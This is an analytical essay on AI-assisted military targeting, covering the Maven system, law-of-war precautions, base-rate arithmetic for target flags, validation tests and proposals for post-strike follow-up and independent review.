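In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". This finding about verification does not depend on whether AI was involved.

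The Pentagon has not published its findings. In October, unnamed sources said officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November there was still no official explanation of the causes, according to a Russian news summary that draws on The Atlantic (72news.ru, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026). The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven therefore rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report.

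### Missing tests and missing follow-up

In a Carnegie Endowment interview with Manson, the host asked what the main AI systems in war do and whether they work at all, then answered that "the government won't tell you". A few accuracy figures for Maven have become public. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars also gives a figure below 30% for desert terrain, where the landscape can change abruptly.

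These numbers are old, come from the system's owner, and give only overall accuracy, not how often a flag was right. Maven may have improved a great deal since 2024, but no independent test is available to confirm it. Whitworth has said that a team of 20 using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Outsiders don't know how he measured performance, so they cannot tell whether the team was more accurate or only faster.

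Error rates for particular settings are not public either. A system might recognise launchers well in open country and badly in a city, just as a pneumonia model can do well at one hospital and poorly at another. A Ukrainian told Air Force Times that automatic targeting by drones in Ukraine captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate may not apply to Maven.

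Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon adopts models faster than it can evaluate them. A strategy published in January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June made reliability a goal but did not assign an office to ensure it or direct money to the work. The military may test the systems in secret, so the lack of published results does not prove that they are untested.

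Measuring errors after deployment would require the military to record which strikes used the software. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, had said computer vision helped find targets for that night's strikes, which hit more than 85 targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those Moore had described.

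If the military cannot tell which strikes relied on the software, it cannot compare their errors with those of other strikes. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used in choosing the target. Whitworth has said that his agency now attaches a standard disclosure to intelligence products generated by AI, which could make a comparison possible. The comparison would still be incomplete, because the assessments mainly respond to reports of civilian harm, and a strike that killed the wrong person would not be counted if nobody reported it.

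## Which medical checks can be carried over to targeting

Armed forces publish too little to show how well their recognition software works, but we can still work out what a convincing test would look like. A regulator sets the standard for a medical model. The nearest equivalent in targeting is the law of war, which applies whether a person or a program first suggested the target.

### What the law asks of an attacker

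The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as law.

The basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition sets no condition on how the attacker found the target, so a tank is still a lawful target if a network correctly recognises it from a pattern no analyst can see.

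But the commander does need to know what kind of object the score refers to. He knows what he would be destroying if the output is "radar station", even if nobody knows how the network recognised it, but not if the output is only "94% military". The Protocol also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and he cannot estimate the advantage of destroying a building without knowing what it is used for.

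People's status can also change quickly. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attackers must spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. A patient's tumour will normally still be there when the surgeon operates, but a soldier can signal surrender in seconds, so a model could identify an enemy soldier correctly and still direct an unlawful attack. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, warns that autonomous weapons do not understand such signals from context as a human does.

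The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. It contains a similar presumption for schools, homes and places of worship, but does not say how much doubt is enough. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of legal commentaries. The revised manual, as quoted in the series, instead tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise.

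A high score could count as information of that kind, since the wording does not require anyone to explain the score. But an officer would have to know how often similar flags have been right to judge how much doubt the score removes.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. A flag from an opaque model can be a lawful reason to look more closely, just as doctors in the EAGLE trial used a flag to decide whom to send for an ultrasound. The flag cannot also serve as the verification. Running the model again adds nothing to the verification, and an analyst who has only the phone records the model used may not add much.

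Which checks are feasible depends on the time available, so a commander under fire can check less than one planning a campaign. The U.S. Department of Defense stated that its 2023 manual gives examples of common precautions and affirms that commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. Lack of time would be a poor excuse, however, if it resulted from the commander's own decision to approve a thousand targets a day.

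Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that the review covers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, and that the state needs further legal advice if those circumstances change. He expects reviewers to examine decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. If a model is opaque, reviewers may not know that the circumstances have changed in a way that matters. For example, a move from summer to winter might destroy the signal the model uses or have no effect on it.

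### Whether soldiers need explanations or predictability

Boothby asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system if nobody knows how it reached them. The system might be right for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning might later produce a disastrous error, as with the pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as low-risk. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests they may have to set different thresholds for different uses, with the highest for decisions such as whether to use a nuclear weapon.

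Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users of military AI need to predict what it will do, and that explanations help little with this. Many autonomous weapons in service contain no AI. Some missiles home in on radar emissions, some anti-tank munitions respond to the sound or vibration of heavy vehicles, and ship defences pick out incoming objects mainly by speed and heading. An operator can use such a weapon responsibly by learning when it works and when it fails.

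Wood compares the user of a weapon with opaque AI to the handler of a military dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to know when it will behave and when it may not. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining the dog's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but says a written description of them would not help a stranger much.

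Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If someone supervises it, a short explanation may omit the factor that causes a mistake, while a full one takes too long to read in combat. Commanders might also assume that anyone can operate a system that comes with explanations, and cut back on training. Wood still wants explanations for engineers, who have time to use them when they design a system or investigate a failure.

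The medical experiments support part of this argument, since heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model. The comparison with dogs is less convincing for software that nominates targets. A handler repeatedly sees what the dog does and usually learns soon afterwards whether it was right. An officer who approves a name on a list may never learn whether the man was a fighter. Without that feedback, long experience could make the officer more confident without making him better at spotting errors. The handler also keeps working with the same dog, whereas the Pentagon wants to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Even a handler who has seen a few hundred correct decisions has little evidence about a mistake that happens once in a thousand.

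Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if they miss more real targets as a result. So his argument does not cover a force that lowers the threshold to get a longer list of targets.

He cites the USS Vincennes's attack on an airliner as an example of people and machines working badly together. He quotes an account that attributes the attack to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, which is nearly the opposite of the error Kahn and colleagues describe. Whichever account is right, an explanation of how the system worked would probably not have saved the passengers.

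Others want users to understand more. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports a widely held view that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. He asks how predictable and well understood an AI weapon should be for each use. Wood quotes his example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is very reliable, its operators cannot know what it will do inside, because they do not know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to a given situation.

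The Red Cross also treats explainability as a factor in responsible use and wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on weapon reviews, goes further and wants a treaty to prohibit systems that people do not sufficiently understand. It argues that people cannot sufficiently predict such systems, and so cannot make sound legal judgements about their use. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* adds that if nobody can reconstruct why a system chose a target, the commander cannot exercise the reasonable judgement the law requires, and nobody can properly assign responsibility afterwards.

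Wood would reject the first step in the campaign group's argument, because a handler can predict a dog without understanding it. The dispute then depends largely on whether predictions from training and testing still hold in war. Geopolitical Hub argues that they often don't, since systems that behave predictably in simulations may produce unexpected results when conditions change or an enemy tries to deceive them. That is a reason to distrust tests that don't resemble combat, but it doesn't show that only an explanation could justify using a system. The disagreement is also partly about words. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on transparency in military AI, notes that people use "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, and a weapon can be predictable and reliable without being explainable, interpretable or understandable.

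The point about responsibility is harder to answer with test results. Boothby observes that people can usually identify and learn from a human decision-maker's mistake, while it may be impossible to find out what went wrong inside an AI system. Investigators can question an analyst, although the reasons he gives may not be his actual reasons. With an opaque model, they would have to rely on experiments, which they could run only if someone had kept the model and its inputs.

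### American policy and the Geneva talks

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The document is unclassified but not public; Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

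The June presidential memorandum that made reliability a goal also ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance issued two months later set deadlines for creating it.

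International rules are developing more slowly. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

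The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement that leaves a binding treaty possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

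Even a strong treaty might leave out much of the software used in targeting. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention. A program that sends a name to an officer for approval does not fit that description, even if the officer approves it in seconds.

### How often a flag would be right

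Suppose a model for identifying fighters has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both higher than those of REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model. The table shows what would happen if an army applied this hypothetical model to 100,000 people.

| Share who are fighters | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
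| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

If 1% of the people are fighters, someone the model flags is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. An officer with no other information would clearly be in doubt, so the Protocol would require him to treat the person as a civilian. If 0.1% are fighters, about eleven of every twelve people the model flags are civilians.

To make 95% of flags correct at a base rate of 1%, the army could allow only 47 false flags among 99,000 civilians, a specificity of about 99.95%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it could allow only about 5 among 99,900, a specificity of about 99.995%. Small changes in specificity therefore greatly change the share of flagged people who are civilians, and a system described as "99% accurate" could have mostly civilians as its targets.

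Independent evidence can help a great deal. If, at the 1% base rate, a second source confirms 90% of the flagged fighters and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged civilians, 810 fighters and about 50 civilians remain, so 94% of the confirmed flags are correct. But this works only if the two sources' errors are independent. If both rely on the same mistaken phone record, the second will tend to confirm the error.

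These numbers matter most for software that, like SKYNET, infers people's status from indirect signs. Public evidence does not establish that a SKYNET score ever led to a strike, so an error rate for the programme cannot be converted into a number of wrongful deaths.

The base rate is usually more favourable for vehicles. Most large tracked vehicles along a front line may well be military, so the base rate there is high. That advantage disappears if the software searches satellite images of a whole country for a few launchers, because nearly everything it examines will be something else.

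### How many verified cases a test needs

An army might report that its model made no mistakes in testing. How reassuring that is depends on the number of cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)^n

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to:

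highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, the army can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 if one case turns out to be wrong.

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 matters in a large campaign. The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran. If they had chosen those targets using a system with that error rate, about 13 would have been wrong.

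The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble the cases in which the army will use the model, and that someone has verified each one. Three thousand video frames of the same tank are closer to one case than to 3,000. Results from 3,000 tanks photographed in a desert are little evidence of how the model will perform on tanks in a city, so the army would need a separate set for each kind of setting in which it wanted to make the claim. A perfect score in 3,000 cases is also much weaker evidence if the answers used to mark them are unreliable.

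### Ground truth for vehicles and for people

Armies can get ground truth for military vehicles that is almost as reliable as a death register. They can park tanks, lorries and buses on a test range, record which is which, and photograph them from the air in different weather. Because the labels come from the people who parked the vehicles, they do not depend on an image analyst's skill or on the model.

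No comparable test range exists for membership of an armed group. The labels would have to come mostly from intelligence files, and the same phone records and informants may supply both the label and the model's inputs. If analysts tend to suspect men who change phones often, a model trained on their files will learn to flag those men too. It would then score well when tested against the same files, even if the suspicions were wrong. Deep Patient had a similar weakness, since it may partly have detected doctors' suspicions, but most of its patients would eventually have been diagnosed using further evidence.

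A strike can make the training labels less accurate. If a force records the people it kills as fighters unless someone proves otherwise, those it wrongly flagged will enter the next training set labelled as fighters.

Armies could sometimes get better labels. In wars between states, *Additional Protocol I* provides for a tribunal when there is doubt whether a captured person is entitled to prisoner-of-war status. An army could compare a model's scores with the findings of such tribunals, or with membership lists captured after the scores were calculated. The people covered would not be a random sample of those the model flags, and a tribunal could still rely on the same intelligence as the model. But at least some of the evidence would be new, and the captured person could dispute it.

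### Testing against an enemy who adapts

An army could validate a model externally by holding back all its data from one region or season during training, then testing the model on that data. This would expose many shortcuts, such as recognising tanks by the colour of the local soil. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and such a test could reveal some of those failures before the weapons are used.

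However, the most relevant data would come from the next war, so they do not exist yet. An enemy, unlike a tumour, will also adapt to make the model fail. An army that learns how its opponent finds tanks will hide them differently or build fake ones. The Protocol lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as legitimate ruses, but forbids soldiers to gain an advantage by pretending to be civilians. Some fighters do so anyway, and a model trained to detect them might then flag real civilians too.

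A signal that nobody recognises might be harder for an enemy to fake, because the enemy does not know what to imitate. But the model's owners would also be less likely to notice if the signal disappeared by chance or the enemy found a way to reproduce it.

Armies can test whether a model is easily deceived by having a team try to fool it, a test medical researchers rarely need. On a range, the team could cover tanks, build decoys and disguise buses, then measure how often the model was wrong. This is practical for vehicles and buildings, though other tricks may still fool a model that passes. Testing with people is much harder, because volunteers who pretend to be fighters or civilians may not behave as real ones do under threat of death.

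### Shortcut audits and visible features

Shortcut audits transfer better than most medical checks. They use data that an army already has, endanger nobody, and do not require the results to be public. Auditors can cover the vehicle in each picture and see whether the model still detects a tank, or put the same tank in front of different backgrounds. They can also train a second model to predict the region or the type of camera from the same images, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

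For a model that scores people, auditors could begin with civilians whose records look suspicious. A journalist, a doctor or an aid worker in a war zone may travel constantly, change phones and speak to fighters. If the model flags such people far more often than other civilians, it is probably detecting contact with an armed group rather than membership in it. The auditors could also check whether the score changes when they alter only a person's district or language. This test addresses the risk of biased data, which UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) names as a possible cause of harmful outcomes, including violations of international law.

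As in medicine, auditors mostly find the shortcuts they think to test for. They also need some people whose status they know independently. Finding shortcuts can be harder for an army because the few people cleared to see the model may not include anyone who knows the region well enough to suspect the right factors.

If researchers can make the signal visible, officers and lawyers can examine it. For many weapons this is already easy, because engineers chose a simple signature such as a radar emission. For a learned model, researchers could use the methods that revealed the slurred wave in the ECG, then test the feature by itself. Finding the feature also has a legal use with no close parallel in medicine. A doctor can act on any sign that predicts disease, but in war a feature can predict membership of an armed group without giving anyone a lawful reason to attack. If the feature were regular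 attendance at a particular mosque, the model might be fairly accurate across the population, but a lawyer would see that attendance does not show that any one worshipper is a fighter.

A visible feature may recover only a small part of the model's accuracy, as the slur did. An army would also want to keep the feature secret, because an enemy who learned about it could avoid it or plant it on someone else.

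### What a randomised trial could and could not test

Researchers cannot copy the trial of the mortality alert in Taiwan by randomly choosing which flagged people to kill. Medical trials require that participants consent or that an ethics committee judge the risk acceptable, and the participants may benefit. People on a target list have not consented and would not benefit, and anyone flagged by mistake would die. A false alarm in Taiwan usually took up a doctor's time, and doctors could stop the extra care once they found nothing wrong.

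Armies could run randomised trials on less dangerous decisions, such as picking targets in an exercise. They could give some analysts the software and others the same images without it, then compare how many real vehicles and decoys each group picked. Adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the software's output would show whether analysts could detect them. An exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of war, but it would provide much better evidence than a count of targets per day.

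During a campaign, an army could run a new model silently, as the Taiwanese researchers did with patients in the control group. Officers would not see the model's flags, and investigators would later compare them with any other evidence that emerged. Nobody would die because of the test, but it would take time, and an army at war may be unwilling to wait. When the targets are people, investigators would also still have too few reliable labels to check the flags against.

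An army can also use extra checks to estimate how many nominations on a list are wrong. Suppose a team has time to re-examine only 50 of 500 approved nominations in depth, beyond the checks that every target receives. If it chooses them at random and finds that 4 are wrong, then about 8% of the whole list, or about 40 nominations, is probably wrong, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. The army would then have to act on that result, because it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible if it attacked the other 450 without checking them further.

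### Following up after a strike

An army needs to keep checking a model even more than a hospital does, because conditions change faster in war. But an army has more difficulty finding out whether the model was right. It may not control the area it attacked, the strike may have destroyed the evidence, and a person killed in the strike cannot show that he was not a fighter.

The US military does publish some information about civilian harm. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), the military's report for 2025 acknowledges that three airstrikes in Yemen killed more than 150 civilians and injured more than 240. Another 18 incidents were still under investigation. Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims, so an error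 rate calculated from the acknowledged cases would be too low. Nor could that rate be used to judge the software unless the military recorded which strikes had used it, and the military could not say whether the software was used in the case of the student killed in Iraq.

RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reports that the Pentagon cut the staff who prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90% and was considering restoring up to half of the lost posts. An unnamed official said no final decision had been made.

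Some of the missing checks would be easy to add. For each target, the army could record the model's version, its score, the data it used and the name of the person who approved the target. It could then follow up a random sample of strikes instead of waiting for reports of civilian deaths, which depend on whether a survivor or a journalist can reach someone who will listen. It should also follow up people whom the model flagged but nobody attacked. They are still alive, so later evidence can show whether the flag was right. They are probably not typical of all flagged people, because officers presumably had some reason not to attack them, but following them up would provide at least a partial estimate of how often the model is wrong.

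### Independent regulation

Under Article 36, the state that wants a weapon also reviews it, whereas medical regulators do not profit from the devices they approve. The article does not require the state to disclose the result. A military lawyer can reject a weapon, but works for the organisation that wants to use it.

Secrecy is a good reason not to publish everything, since an enemy could use a list of the model's weaknesses, but it does not rule out independent testing. Medical regulators examine confidential company data without releasing it, and a state could give the same access to inspectors with security clearance who report to the legislature instead of the defence ministry. Allies could also test each other's systems on their own ranges. Either arrangement might have helped in a case like Epic's sepsis model.

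Such inspectors would need a standard to apply. Boothby's thresholds could provide one, if states agreed on how to measure trustworthiness and how much of it each use requires. He also wants testers to check whether a system will reliably warn its operator when something goes wrong. To do this, they would need a list of all the possible causes, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete for an opaque model.

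The people at risk would still have less protection than patients. A patient whom REDMOD flags can ask for another scan, get a second opinion or refuse surgery. Someone on a target list does not know about the flag and cannot correct a mistake in the records behind it, so other people have to look for the mistake before the strike.
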